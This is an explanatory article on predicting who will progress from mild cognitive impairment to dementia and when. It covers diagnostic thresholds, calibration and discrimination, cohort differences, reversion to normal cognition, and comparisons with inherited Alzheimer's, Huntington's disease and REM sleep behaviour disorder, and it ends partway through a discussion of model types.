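# Forecasting the progression from early cognitive change to dementia, and why long-range forecasts are hard to validate

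## What is being predicted when someone may be on the way to dementia?

Dementia is a decline in memory, thinking or judgement severe enough that a person can no longer manage everyday life alone. It affects over 55 million people worldwide, according to *Limited generalizability and high risk of bias in multivariable models*, a review of dementia prediction models (Vermeulen, Andersson and colleagues, 2025). *Cerebrospinal Fluid Amyloid and Tau Biomarker Changes* estimates that Alzheimer's disease causes 60 to 70% of cases. In Alzheimer's, abnormal proteins usually build up in the brain for ten to twenty years before anyone notices a symptom, and several more years can pass between the first lapses and dementia.

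Forecasting tries to use the long period before dementia. A model takes the results of a memory test, brain scan or blood sample and estimates whether a person will decline, and sometimes when. Doctors want these estimates to guide treatment, patients want them to plan ahead, and trial designers want them to enrol people who would get worse during the trial without treatment. All of them need a defined event to forecast, but because the disease is so gradual, the definition of that event is partly a convention.

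### From normal cognition to dementia

Researchers divide the course of Alzheimer's disease into stages. In the preclinical stage, biomarkers (measurable signs of disease in blood, spinal fluid or a brain scan) are abnormal but the person has no cognitive impairment. Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) comes next. The person's cognition has measurably declined, by more than age explains, but the decline does not yet seriously interfere with daily life. When someone with MCI also has abnormal Alzheimer's markers, many researchers call the stage prodromal. Dementia begins when the person loses independence.

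MCI describes how someone functions and leaves the cause open. *Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) calls for keeping symptoms and cause separate, because other disorders can produce the same symptoms and many people die with Alzheimer's changes in the brain without ever having had symptoms. (Specialists still dispute whether abnormal markers alone amount to a disease.) A forecast for someone with MCI therefore covers a mixed group: some have Alzheimer's disease, some have another brain disease such as Lewy body disease, and some have nothing progressive.

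The biological changes usually come in a set order. First, fragments of the protein amyloid clump into plaques between nerve cells, which are visible on a positron emission tomography (PET) scan. Petersen, Milà-Alomà and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting onset of symptomatic Alzheimerʼs disease with plasma p-tau217 clocks*, describe a plaque burden that rises for about 10 to 20 years while cognition stays normal, then levels off around the time symptoms start. Tangles of a second protein, tau, show up on scans later and increase as symptoms get worse. Brain shrinkage follows, and then the symptoms. Jack and colleagues place p-tau217, a form of tau that dissolves in blood, alongside amyloid, well before tangles become visible on a scan, so a blood test can detect the disease early.

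The 2024 criteria turn this order into a grid of biological stages against clinical ones. *Validating the Amyloid Cascade Through the Revised Criteria of Alzheimer's Association Workgroup* sets out the expected pairing:

| Biological stage | What scans show | Expected clinical stage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Amyloid only | 1: cognitively intact |
| B | Tau in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory | 2: subtle change |
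| C | Moderate tau in the outer brain (neocortex) | 3: MCI |
| D | Severe tau in the outer brain | 4 to 6: mild, moderate, severe dementia |

Plenty of people sit off the diagonal, with symptoms milder or worse than their scans would suggest.

The timing is clearest in inherited Alzheimer's disease, because carriers of the rare mutations tend to fall ill at a fairly predictable age and researchers can count back from it. The Dominantly Inherited Alzheimer Network (DIAN) has enrolled more than 600 members of families with these mutations. *15 years of longitudinal genetic, clinical, cognitive, imaging, and biochemical measures* reports amyloid changes up to two decades before expected onset, rising tau in spinal fluid and thinning of the cortex 10 to 15 years before, and falling cognitive scores 5 to 10 years before. The common, late-life form of the disease has no expected date of onset,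 so forecasters have to estimate one.

The markers also rise at uneven rates. *Alzheimer's disease*, a 2026 review, describes S-shaped curves that rise slowly, then steeply, then level off. Once a marker has levelled off, it provides little information about timing, so a high amyloid scan in someone with MCI is little help in predicting when dementia will begin. Marker levels do not separate the stages cleanly either. In *The dynamics of biomarkers across the clinical spectrum of Alzheimer’s disease*, the values of every marker overlapped between people with normal cognition, MCI and dementia.

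### A threshold laid across a slope

Conversion is a recorded move to a worse diagnostic category, such as from MCI to dementia. It can happen when a test score falls below a cut-off, a clinician gives a worse rating, or a doctor decides that the patient's trouble with household accounts now counts as a loss of independence. It does not require any change in the brain that day.

Studies most often rate impairment with the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR). A clinician interviews the person and someone who knows them well, then grades memory, orientation, judgement, community life, home life and personal care. The overall grade is 0 for no impairment, 0.5 for very mild impairment, and 1, 2 or 3 for mild, moderate or severe dementia. A grade of 0.5 alone does not separate MCI from dementia. People with MCI typically have a CDR of 0.5, but many of the studies that Vermeulen and colleagues reviewed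 also accept a diagnosis of Alzheimer's dementia at a CDR of 0.5 or 1, provided the patient scores 20 to 26 on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE, a 30-point test) and meets the clinical criteria for probable Alzheimer's disease.

Consider an imagined patient, Anna, whom a research clinic sees every spring from the age of 70. Her markers are abnormal throughout. These are the visits at which something changed:

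| Age | MMSE | CDR | What her daughter reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 29 | 0 | Nothing unusual |
| 73 | 28 | 0.5 | Repeats questions, misplaces things |
| 75 | 26 | 0.5 | Can no longer handle bills; the doctor diagnoses probable Alzheimer's disease |
| 77 | 23 | 1 | Cannot shop or cook without help |

A study that allows a dementia diagnosis at a CDR of 0.5 dates her conversion to 75, while one that requires a CDR of 1 dates it to 77. If a model had forecast, when she was 70, that dementia would come at 76, it would be a year late by the first definition and a year early by the second. If the question had been whether she would convert within six years, the first study would count her as a converter and the second would count her as stable.

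A forecast of symptom onset would predict yet another date. Petersen and colleagues count onset from the first visit at which a previously unimpaired person with positive markers has a CDR above 0 and a pattern of symptoms typical of Alzheimer's disease. For Anna, that is the visit at age 73. The person must also still be impaired at the last visit, because some people improve. Whether Anna's visit at 73 counts as onset therefore depends on whether she is still impaired at her last visit, years later.

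The definitions differ considerably between studies. Vermeulen and colleagues found seven sets of criteria for MCI across 62 modelling studies, of which 56 predicted Alzheimer's dementia and six predicted dementia of any kind. The choice of outcome can substantially change the conversion rate. *The predictive power of neuropsychological measures in MCI* followed 349 hospital patients for about three years, and 37.8% developed dementia, but only 41% of those had Alzheimer's disease. If the researchers had counted only Alzheimer's dementia, the conversion rate in the same patients would have been roughly 15%.

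How a study defines the starting condition matters as much as how it defines the outcome. *Mild Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* describes a study in which 12% of patients who had initially scored 1 to 1.5 standard deviations below average on at least two tests developed dementia, compared with 50% of those who had scored more than 2 standard deviations below. A stricter definition of mild cognitive impairment (MCI) selects people who have already declined further.

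The date of onset is even less certain because people are assessed only at visits. Anna's clinic knows only that her CDR rose at some point between the springs when she was 72 and 73. Petersen and colleagues therefore treat onset as falling somewhere between the last unimpaired visit and the first symptomatic one. Statisticians call this kind of incomplete knowledge about when an event happened "censoring".

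### Whether, by when, and when

"Will Anna get dementia?" can mean at least three things: whether she ever will, whether she will within a fixed period such as five years, or at what age she will. A healthy 68-year-old with newly abnormal markers may well develop dementia eventually but be very unlikely to develop it in the next three years. A 90-year-old with the same markers may die before developing dementia. Death is therefore a competing risk, an event that prevents the predicted one from happening.

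Classifiers address the yes-or-no question of whether someone will develop dementia. They learn from past participants whom researchers have labelled "converter" or "stable", and they give a new person one of these labels or a probability of it. The "stable" label is the weak point because it means only that the person had not converted when observation stopped. A classifier trained on three years of follow-up therefore predicts only whether someone will convert within three years. If most people in a cohort are still alive and under observation, no classifier can learn from it who will ever convert.

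A survival model is the natural tool for predicting the risk of dementia over a fixed period. It produces a curve showing the probability of remaining free of dementia at each later date, from which one can read the risk at two, five or eight years. It also uses data from people who left the study early, counting them for as long as researchers could observe them. The usual version, the Cox model, estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the rate at which people develop dementia.

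A time-to-onset model gives a date, an age or a number of years. Petersen and colleagues wanted to predict "not just if, but also when" symptoms would begin. Using the same blood test for both, they estimated the probability of symptoms with Cox models and the age at which symptoms start with regressions. Researchers can fit such a regression only to people whose onset they have already observed, so it estimates roughly when symptoms would begin if they begin at all.

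### How to score a forecast

Every risk estimate needs a horizon, the period it covers. Anna's risk of dementia at 70 might be 5% over two years, 30% over six and 60% over twelve, so "a 30% risk" can't be interpreted without its horizon. Vermeulen and colleagues included only models with a horizon of at least two years, reasoning that conversion from MCI most often happens within three to five years.

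Discrimination is how well a model ranks people by risk. For example, a model might give risks of 60% and 30% to two people who later converted, and 40% and 10% to two who did not. Pairing each converter with each non-converter gives four pairs. The converter had the higher risk in three of them, but not in the fourth (30% against 40%). The area under the curve, or AUC, is the share of pairs ranked correctly, which here is 0.75. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0. The C-index extends this to survival models by measuring how often the person with the higher risk converted sooner. Petersen and colleagues report C-indexes between 0.73 and 0.79 in their main analyses, so their models ranked roughly three in four pairs correctly.

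Calibration is whether the predicted risks match what happens. If a model gives 100 people a 30% risk, about 30 of them should convert. Good discrimination does not guarantee this. Suppose 300 people fall into three groups of 100, with true five-year risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, and that 70 people convert, exactly as those risks imply. A model tells the groups that their risks are 20%, 40% and 80%. It has ranked everyone perfectly by true risk, but it has predicted 140 conversions, and every single person has heard a number twice too high. Its AUC, counting ties as half, is 0.69. A model that gave the *true* risks would also score 0.69, because doubling every number changes the order of no pair. (Even the true risks fall well short of 1.0, since chance decides who converts within each group.)

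The doubled model would do no harm in a trial that only needs to identify the highest-risk third of volunteers, but a patient deciding whether to sell a house needs to know whether the risk is 40% or 80%.

A forecast of when symptoms will begin can be judged by its error in years. If a model predicts symptoms at 76 and they begin at 73, the absolute error is three years. Studies tend to report the median error. If the errors for five people are 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 years, the median is 3, even though one forecast was off by 12. In Petersen and colleagues' study, the median error was 3.0 to 3.7 years, so about half the forecasts were off by more than that.

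### Who takes part in the studies

Most of these models use data from a single source, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). Vermeulen and colleagues found ADNI data in 55 of their 62 studies. ADNI began in 2003 as a North American public-private partnership to test whether scans, other biomarkers and cognitive tests could together track the progression of MCI and early Alzheimer's disease. Participants come back about once a year, according to *Measurement of Dimensions of Self-awareness of Memory Function*.

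ADNI volunteers differ from older people in general. *Temporalis muscle biomarkers from routine brain MRI and risk of dementia* compares 750 of them with 532 participants in the Atherosclerosis Risk in Communities study (ARIC), which recruited from the general population of several US communities. The ADNI group was 7% Black and 42% women, compared with 24% and 53% in ARIC. The ADNI group was also about two years younger, scored higher on the MMSE (27.9 vs. 26.7) and more often carried APOE ε4, the main common genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's disease (42% vs. 34%).

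The Knight Alzheimer's Disease Research Center in St. Louis starts following people earlier than ADNI does. In the samples Petersen and colleagues used, 8.5% of Knight participants had any impairment at their first blood draw, compared with 48.3% in ADNI, and their median age was about 68 rather than 73. The Knight cohort is therefore better suited to studying the preclinical stage. The National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC) pools records from research centres across the United States. *Drawing a line* found that NACC participants are more diverse than ADNI's. Volunteers at such centres still tend to be well educated, though, and those in *Adverse childhood experiences influence markers of neurodegeneration risk in older adults*, from the Wake Forest centre, averaged 16 years of schooling.

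The town of Hisayama in Japan is close to the opposite case. Researchers there invite every resident aged 65 or over, and Takabatake, Ohara and colleagues (2025) report in *Short-term and long-term reversion rates to normal cognition and their contributing factors* that more than 92% have taken part in each recent survey. However, the surveys take place only every five years.

Patients in ordinary clinics differ again, because they come when they or their families are already worried, and many arrive late. Jones, Lee and Patel (2025), in *Trajectory of patients over five years in Multispecialty Interprofessional Team Memory Clinics*, reviewed the charts of 751 people at a Canadian primary-care memory clinic. The patients' median age was 75, and 70% scored 25 or less on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a 30-point test on which 26 or more is usually considered normal.

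### How often MCI leads to dementia

The commonly quoted figure of 10 to 15% of people with MCI developing dementia each year applies to memory clinics. *Reversible predictors of reversion from mild cognitive impairment to normal cognition* compares it with annual rates of 6 to 10% in population studies and 1 to 2% among older people in general.

*Should all MCI with Alzheimer's biological diagnosis receive anti-amyloid therapy?* (Rossini and Pappalettera, 2026) summarises a 2025 meta-analysis of 66 studies, which gives the best recent estimate for clinics. Overall, 41.5% of participants developed dementia, at an average of 10.9% a year. The yearly rate was 13.1% in studies with three years of follow-up and 7.8% in those with more than five. A likely reason is that the people closest to dementia develop it early, leaving a group that progresses more slowly, although this comparison is between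 different studies and doesn't follow the same patients over time. Whatever the reason, applying the three-year rate to a ten-year period would probably overstate the risk.

Those figures cover MCI from any cause, and they are higher for people with abnormal Alzheimer's markers. Rossini and Pappalettera cite an analysis of 1,607 people with MCI from 13 cohorts, in which 59% of those with both amyloid and tau abnormalities developed dementia within three years.

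Community figures are lower. Takabatake and colleagues found that five years after an MCI diagnosis in Hisayama, 27.9% of people had dementia, 26.8% still had MCI, 31.3% had returned to normal cognition and 14.0% had died. The dementia figure works out at about 6% a year. Over the five years, 14.6% of those under 75 developed dementia, compared with 34.2% of those 75 or older.

Studies of the same cohort can report very different rates of progression. In the ADNI studies that Vermeulen and colleagues tabulate, the share of people with MCI who converted ranges from 16.8% to 65.6%, presumably because each team selected different participants and followed them for different periods. A model's predictions reflect the rate in the data used to build it, and this is often where poor calibration starts. *Rate of progression of mild cognitive impairment to dementia* (2009), a meta-analysis of 41 cohorts,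 reported that the cumulative share progressing to dementia was 39.2% in specialist settings and 21.9% in population studies. If a model built on the specialist rate were used in the community, with nothing else changed, it would overstate risk by a factor of about 1.8, and its AUC would not reveal the error.

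## Why do people at the same stage decline at different speeds?

Conversion rates describe groups, but people with the same diagnosis can fare very differently. Some of the variation comes from their brains and general health, and some from how clinics measure cognition.

### Several diseases in one brain

Older people with Alzheimer's disease often have another brain disease. Pathologists commonly find Lewy bodies, clumps of the protein alpha-synuclein that also occur in Parkinson's disease. They also find deposits of the protein TDP-43, damage from blocked or leaking blood vessels, and amyloid in the vessel walls (cerebral amyloid angiopathy).

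*Association of TDP-43 proteinopathy, cerebral amyloid angiopathy, and Lewy bodies* reports that 279 of 436 people with Alzheimer's pathology at autopsy also had substantial TDP-43 deposits, amyloid angiopathy or both. Each was associated with about as fast a decline as Alzheimer's pathology was. More than half of the people a pathologist would diagnose with Alzheimer's disease may therefore have declined partly for other reasons.

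*Effects of concurrent neuropathologies with Alzheimer disease neuropathologic change on cognitive decline* compares combinations of brain pathology using autopsies and earlier test scores from 808 NACC participants. People who had Lewy bodies as well as Alzheimer's pathology declined faster than people with Alzheimer's pathology alone on four of five cognitive measures. The effects of the two diseases added up, as if each did its damage independently. People who had TDP-43 as well as Alzheimer's pathology declined faster on three measures, though on two of them the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Having vascular injury as well as Alzheimer's pathology made a difference on only one measure.

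The evidence on TDP-43 is less consistent than that on Lewy bodies. *Neuropathology in a diverse cohort of oldest‐old*, an autopsy study of people who lived past 90, found TDP-43 in nearly a quarter of brains but no relationship with cognitive impairment. Part of the difficulty is that detection depends on the antibody stain, with one revealing deposits in 35% of cases and another in 18%. *Prevalence of mixed pathologies in the aging brain*, a review, found Alzheimer's and Lewy body pathology more often in people with cognitive decline, but no significant difference for TDP-43 or vascular damage. The review explains that studies may have defined vascular damage differently and that too few had reported on TDP-43.

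All of this evidence comes from autopsies. A forecast based only on amyloid and tau will be the same for someone with Alzheimer's disease alone and someone who also has Lewy bodies, although the second person will probably decline faster.

### Different forms of Alzheimer's disease, and different tolerance of it

Alzheimer's disease itself also varies. Wisch, McKay and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of amyloid chronicity and EYO in autosomal dominant Alzheimer's disease*, note that tau differs considerably between people in where it appears on scans and how fast it accumulates. Its location affects symptoms because different brain regions support different abilities. Most patients lose memory first, but some first lose language, vision or planning.

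These forms may also progress at different speeds, although the evidence is indirect. *Disease duration in autosomal dominant familial Alzheimer disease* (Pavisic, Nicholas and colleagues, 2020) studied 256 people with inherited Alzheimer's disease. Among carriers of mutations in the gene *PSEN1*, those whose first cognitive symptoms were not in memory survived 49% longer after onset than those whose memory failed first. The researchers classified people by symptoms rather than by tau scans, and survival is only a rough guide to how fast thinking declines.

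Even amyloid does not always follow the usual course. Wisch and colleagues examined scans from 379 carriers of inherited mutations, of whom 101 had very little amyloid at their first scan. Most of the 101 were more than ten years from their expected onset, when a low reading is unsurprising. But 23% were within ten years of it, and mutations in the gene *APP* accounted for 64% of this group, compared with 13% of the whole cohort. A forecast based on amyloid would have placed these people much too early in the disease.

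Resilience is the ability to keep functioning despite a given amount of brain damage. For example, in the Nun Study, which followed a group of Catholic sisters, those without small, deep strokes seemed to tolerate more Alzheimer's pathology before they developed dementia. Wisch and colleagues say that cardiovascular health and education affect how impaired people become.

The effect of resilience is hard to quantify because resilience can't be tested directly. Researchers usually infer it from the gap between the damage they can measure and the person's performance, but undetected disease and errors in the cognitive tests also contribute to that gap. In the cohort that Wisch and colleagues studied, the estimated time since amyloid became abnormal explained 19% of the variation in cognitive scores. The other 81% should not all be attributed to resilience.

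### Other illness and noisy tests

Cognitive scores also depend on a person's general health and on the day of the test. *Longitudinal Patterns and Predictors of Cognitive Impairment Classification Stability* lists depression, fatigue, poor sleep, nutritional deficiencies and social anxiety among the reasons someone may appear impaired at one visit but not the next. Takabatake and colleagues found that people with MCI in Hisayama were more likely to return to normal cognition if they had lower blood pressure, no diabetes and a stronger grip. These associations do not establish that treating diabetes or high blood pressure would restore cognition.

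Older people also develop symptoms sooner after a positive blood test, and they face a much larger competing risk of death. Over five years, 17.1% of the Hisayama residents with MCI who were 75 or older died, compared with 7.3% of those under 75.

A recent trial, *Computerised cognitive training combined with nutritional counseling in mild cognitive impairment*, illustrates how unstable a classification based on one test can be. All 228 participants scored 24 or less on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment at the start, within the trial's MCI range. Six months later, 55% scored above 24, including 62% of the 168 who had started with scores of 22 to 24. The trial compared four combinations of computer training and dietary advice, and the proportion scoring above 24 did not differ significantly between them. The improvement could reflect practice with the test, chance, or a benefit common to all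 four combinations, and these explanations cannot be separated without an untreated group.

Chance alone can often move a person near a cut-off from one stage to another. Suppose a woman's scores vary around a true average of 25 with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a study counts 24 or below as MCI. She will score in the MCI range on about 40% of test days. If the study enrols her on one of those days, she has about a 60% chance of "returning to normal" at her next visit, even though nothing about her has changed. The same noise limits forecasts of the scores themselves, and entrants in an open forecasting competition failed to predict them.

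### How many people with MCI return to normal

Return to normal cognition, or reversion, is common outside specialist clinics. *Longitudinal Patterns and Predictors* cites meta-analyses that put it at about 25 to 30% in community studies and 8 to 14% in clinics, probably because clinic patients are more impaired to begin with. Individual studies vary much more widely, with community rates in one review ranging from about 6% to 53% over a single year.

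Researchers in Sydney reassessed a population sample of people with MCI after two years. *Factors Predicting Reversion from Mild Cognitive Impairment to Normal Cognitive Functioning* reports that 66 had returned to normal, 157 still had MCI and only 11 had developed dementia. Reversion was less likely in people with problems in several areas of cognition, at least one moderately or severely impaired area, or a relative or friend who had noticed memory trouble. This fits the idea that many who reverted had been borderline cases.

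Age makes a large difference. In Hisayama, 51.2% of people with MCI who were under 75 had returned to normal five years later, compared with 21.8% of those aged 75 or over.

Many of these recoveries do not last. Takabatake and colleagues followed one group of Hisayama residents for a second five-year period. Of those who had returned to normal by the first follow-up, 48.1% were still normal five years later, 32.7% had MCI again and 5.8% had dementia. Most of the others had died. Of everyone who had MCI at the start, 18.1% had normal cognition after ten years.

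Among people who recover from mild cognitive impairment (MCI), the risk of later decline seems to depend on how impaired they were. *The Clinical Course of Early and Late Mild Cognitive Impairment* compares people who had reverted to normal with people who had been normal throughout. Those who had reverted from late MCI, the more impaired category, went on to develop late MCI significantly more often than the comparison group, so a normal result after late MCI does not mean the extra risk is gone. Those who had reverted from early MCI did no worse than the comparison group.

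### What reversion does to a one-way forecast

Most survival models treat conversion as permanent and use no data from a person after it is recorded. This is reasonable for death and mostly reasonable for dementia, but it works poorly for the move from normal cognition to MCI.

Studies with more visits record more conversions. Suppose a healthy person has a 5% chance of scoring below the MCI cut-off by chance at any one visit. Over ten independent visits, the chance of at least one such score is 40%. A study that counts the first abnormal result as conversion will record many conversions that later visits would have reversed, and it will record more of them with annual visits than with visits every five years. Requiring a second abnormal result removes many of the false conversions but delays confirmation of the real ones.

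Ignoring reversion can also inflate long-range forecasts of dementia. At the five-year Hisayama rates, out of 100 people with MCI, about 28 would have dementia after five years, 14 would have died and 58 would be alive without dementia. A model without reversion counts all 58 as still having MCI and predicts that 28% of them, or about 16 people, will develop dementia in the next five years. But 31 of the 58 would have returned to normal, and the Hisayama rate of dementia after reversion was only 5.8%. If the other 27 keep the original risk, there would be about 9 new cases among the 58, and the ten-year forecast falls from 44% to 37%. This is only an illustration, because the 5.8% is based on about three people and those whose MCI persists may have a higher risk than those with a new diagnosis.

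A multistate model handles this better. It estimates the rates at which people move between normal cognition, MCI, dementia and death, and it allows for moves from MCI back to normal. But it still requires enough visits to capture those moves, and it can count noise in test scores as real recovery.

### How exact a forecast is when the cause is known

Carriers of dominantly inherited Alzheimer's mutations are a useful comparison because their diagnosis is much more certain. Almost all of them will develop the disease, so a forecast only needs to predict when.

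Alzforum's *Family History Accounts for Some of the Spread in Age at Onset* (2014) describes a meta-analysis of 387 affected families, including 1,307 people whose age at onset was known. A parent's age at onset explained about 38% of the variance in their child's age at onset (R² 0.384). Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, knowing the parent's age reduces the standard deviation by less than 38%. If onset ages have a standard deviation of 10 years, for example, it falls to 7.8.

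The specific mutation is a better guide to when symptoms begin than to how long people live afterwards. In the British and Irish families that Pavisic and colleagues studied, the mutation accounted for 67% of the variance in onset age, and mutation and family together for 72%. The mutation accounted for only 6% of the variance in survival after onset, and family for 18%. Among those who had died, survival after onset ranged from 2 to 32 years.

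These analyses were mostly retrospective studies of people who were already ill. In *The landscape of autosomal-dominant Alzheimer's disease*, Liu, Marsh and colleagues (2025) also checked the predictions against DIAN participants who became impaired while under observation. Both the average onset age for the mutation and the parent's onset age were predictive in this group.

Even people with the same mutation can develop symptoms at ages decades apart. *Association of Alzheimer Disease With Life Expectancy in People With Down Syndrome* calculates the range of ages within which 95% of carriers would develop symptoms. For inherited Alzheimer's disease, the median range was 20.5 years. In the largest cohorts, it was 29 years for one *PSEN2* mutation and 33 years for one *PSEN1* mutation. In Down syndrome, where the extra chromosome 21 carries an extra copy of *APP*, the range was 24.9 years.

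Other genes account for some of this. *APOE and genetic risk variants influence Alzheimer's disease onset* covered 957 people with Down syndrome and 100 people who had an extra copy of *APP* without Down syndrome. The predicted median age at onset differed by 10 years between those with the lowest and highest genetic risk. In the 2014 meta-analysis, the average difference across all *APOE* types was only about three years. The newer study combined *APOE* with many other risk genes, and its participants had a different genetic cause of disease.

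### Huntington's disease: a count of repeats and a date

Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder of movement, thinking and mood, is probably the best case for a long-range forecast. Its single cause is a stretch of DNA in which the letters CAG repeat too many times. A laboratory can count the repeats at any age, and more repeats lead to earlier onset.

The standard model, which Langbehn, Hayden and Paulsen (2010), in *CAG-Repeat Length and the Age of Onset in Huntington Disease (HD)*, set out and tested, draws on 2,913 people from 40 centres. It includes 615 who had not yet received a diagnosis. A regression based only on diagnosed patients would leave out people who fall ill late or never, and would therefore predict onset too early. The model has two equations:

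Mean age at onset = 21.54 + exp(9.556 − 0.146 × CAG)

Standard deviation = √[35.55 + exp(17.72 − 0.3269 × CAG)]

For someone with 42 repeats, the mean onset age is about 52 years, with a standard deviation of 9.5. With 50 repeats, the mean falls to 31 and the standard deviation to 6.3. The model assumes that onset ages follow a logistic distribution, a symmetrical bell shape with slightly heavier tails than the normal curve.

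A person's current age also changes the forecast. For someone with 42 repeats, the chance of onset, judged from birth, is about 9% by age 40 and about 92% by age 65. If that person reaches 40 without onset, the chance of onset by 65 becomes (92 − 9) ÷ (100 − 9), or 91%. Langbehn, Brinkman and Falush give the same figure in *A new model for prediction of the age of onset and penetrance*, with a confidence interval of 90 to 93%.

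That narrow interval describes how precisely the researchers know the probability of onset, but the date is much less certain. By the same equations, the middle 80% of this person's possible onset ages runs from about 44 to 64. Someone deciding whether to have children, change careers or retire early would have to plan for a twenty-year range.

The share of variance in age at onset that repeat length explains differs between studies. It is about 50 to 60% in *Age-at-onset in Huntington disease*, 73% in *Childhood to Adult Neurodevelopment in Gene-Expanded Huntington's Disease (ChANGE-HD) study protocol*, and over 80% for childhood-onset disease in *The Association between CAG Repeat Length and Age of Onset*. One likely reason is that R² rises when a sample contains a wider range of repeat lengths. With shorter repeats, age at onset can vary widely even among people with the same repeat length.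 *Huntington's Disease and Huntington's Disease‐like 2 (HDL2) in Martinique* describes three people with 40 repeats who developed symptoms at 42, 58 and 73.

The table converts some of these figures into the percentage of the spread that remains once the predictor is known. A value of 70% means that a standard deviation of 10 years would fall to 7.

| Disease | Predictor | Variance in onset age explained | Standard deviation remaining |
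|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited Alzheimer's | Parent's age at onset | 38% | 78% |
| Inherited Alzheimer's | Mutation | 67% | 57% |
| Inherited Alzheimer's | Mutation and family | 72% | 53% |
| Huntington's | CAG repeat length | 50–60% | 71–63% |

Langbehn and colleagues also tested the model on new people, which is rare for a forecast of this kind. They followed 610 carriers who were undiagnosed at the start, 81 of whom were later diagnosed. The predicted two-year risks were reasonably close to what happened, although somewhat too low for the people at highest risk. A rival model overestimated risk for about 85% of the participants. The median follow-up was only two years, so the test provides little direct evidence about the accuracy of a forecast 25 years ahead.

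Diagnosis was uncertain even in Huntington's disease. Clinicians were supposed to make the diagnosis only when they were at least 99% confident that the movement signs were unmistakable, yet they later withdrew 12 of the 81 diagnoses. They also differed significantly in the threshold they applied. Some of the apparent spread in onset ages must therefore come from clinicians' judgments.

### REM sleep behaviour disorder: a strong warning without a date

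People with REM sleep behaviour disorder act out their dreams because the muscle paralysis that normally accompanies dreaming fails. When the disorder occurs without another neurological disease, it is often an early sign of Parkinson's disease or Lewy body dementia, and less often of multiple system atrophy, a rarer disorder of movement and automatic body functions.

*Risk and predictors of dementia and parkinsonism* (Postuma, Iranzo, Hu and colleagues, 2019), the largest study listed here, followed 1,280 patients at 24 centres. They developed one of these diseases at a rate of 6.3% a year, and the estimated risk after 12 years was 73.5%. A constant 6.3% a year would compound to only about 54% over 12 years. Either the risk rises with time or the patients followed longest were unusual. Average follow-up was 4.6 years, so relatively few patients contributed to the 12-year figure.

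Long-run estimates from single centres differ considerably. *Neurodegenerative Disorder Risk in Idiopathic REM Sleep Behavior Disorder* (Iranzo, Fernández-Arcos and colleagues, 2014), a Barcelona study, estimated a risk of 33.1% at five years, 75.7% at ten and 90.9% at 14. A Canadian study of 93 patients, summarised in *Longitudinal Studies of Sleep Disturbances in Parkinson's Disease*, estimated 17.7% at five years and 40.6% at ten. A doctor could therefore give a patient a ten-year risk of 41% or 76%, depending on which clinic's data the doctor used.

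Some signs help to identify people at higher risk, but they do not show when a person will convert. In the multicentre study, abnormal results on movement tests were associated with roughly three times the rate of conversion, a poor sense of smell with 2.6 times the rate, and MCI with roughly twice the rate.

Which disease someone will develop is even harder to predict. In the multicentre study, cognitive measures were the only predictive markers that differed at the start between people who first developed dementia and those who first developed parkinsonism (slowness, stiffness and tremor). Smaller studies often have too few cases to examine the question. In *Susceptibility and diffusion MRI biomarkers predict development of Parkinsonism in iRBD*, 21 of 79 participants converted, but only one developed Lewy body dementia.

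### How much of the spread could better measurement remove?

Test noise is the easiest part to reduce. If the errors were independent, averaging four test sessions would halve the standard deviation for the woman whose true score is 25, from 2 points to 1. But her rounded average would still fall in the MCI range about 31% of the time, because her true score is so close to the cut-off. Forecasting her score or level of independence would avoid some of the problem the cut-off creates. Agreed diagnostic standards and more frequent visits would make onset dates less uncertain.

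Tests that detect Lewy bodies and TDP-43 during life could reduce the uncertainty further by separating people who now receive the same forecast. Tau scans might separate people with different forms of Alzheimer's disease, and genetic scores might further narrow the range of likely outcomes. The autopsy and genetic studies suggest that these gains could be substantial, but the percentages from different studies can't be added together because the causes overlap and the studies measure different outcomes.

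More precise amyloid measurements would probably help less, because in a study by Wisch and colleagues, most of the uncertainty lay in what happened after amyloid became abnormal. The study used a biomarker clock, a model that turns an amyloid level into an estimated number of years since that change. For people whom researchers had observed crossing the threshold, the estimated date was off by an average of 1.15 years, or 2.66 years when the model was built without their data. But among 22 people who developed symptoms during the study, the estimated date explained only 45% of the variance in onset age. Across the larger group, half had an observed or expected onset between 6 and 18 years after amyloid became abnormal.

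Huntington's disease suggests that when people decline may still vary considerably even with a good measurement of the cause. Other genes and inconsistent diagnoses explain some of this variation, and researchers may find further causes. But events after the forecast, such as a stroke or a serious illness, can also affect when a person declines, and a baseline test can at best estimate their probability.

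## How well do models pick out who will develop dementia?

Many models rank people's risk of dementia well in the cohort that supplied their data, with AUCs of 0.8 or 0.9. Researchers have tested far fewer models on other people, and the results there vary much more. A model that ranks people well also may not explain why they decline at different speeds.

### Three kinds of model, one patient

At 73, Anna has a CDR of 0.5, an MMSE score of 28 and abnormal markers. A clinic could put her data into a Cox model, a machine-learning classifier or a disease progression model, and each would produce a different kind of result.

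A Cox model starts from a reference patient's chance of staying free of dementia at each later date. It then multiplies the rate of conversion by a factor for each way a new patient differs from the reference. *Individualized prediction of clinical progression to dementia using plasma biomarkers* (Honey, van Maurik and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model for people with MCI at an Amsterdam memory clinic. It uses age, sex, MMSE score and the blood level of GFAP, a protein that support cells in the brain release when they react to damage. The reference patient's risk of dementia is 2% at one year, 20% at three years and 50% at five. Each extra year of age multiplies the rate by 0.97, being a woman by 1.59, each extra MMSE point by 0.89, and each extra standard deviation of GFAP (on a log scale) by 1.89.

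Anna is about eight years older than the average patient at that clinic and scores one point higher on the MMSE. Both differences lower her rate, but being a woman raises it. If the reference is an average patient, these effects roughly cancel, and with an average GFAP level her three-year risk would be about 20%. If her GFAP is one standard deviation above average, her chance of avoiding dementia for three years falls to 0.80^1.89, or 0.66, so her risk is 34%. Her five-year risk at that GFAP level is 73%. The model assumes that a high GFAP today matters as much in year five as in year one.

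A random forest, a common type of classifier, combines several hundred decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to Anna's data, such as whether her hippocampus (a structure needed for memory) is below a certain volume or whether she recalled fewer than five words from a list, and then classifies her as a "converter" or not. If 350 of 500 trees classify her as a converter, her score is 0.70, but her real risk may not be 70%.

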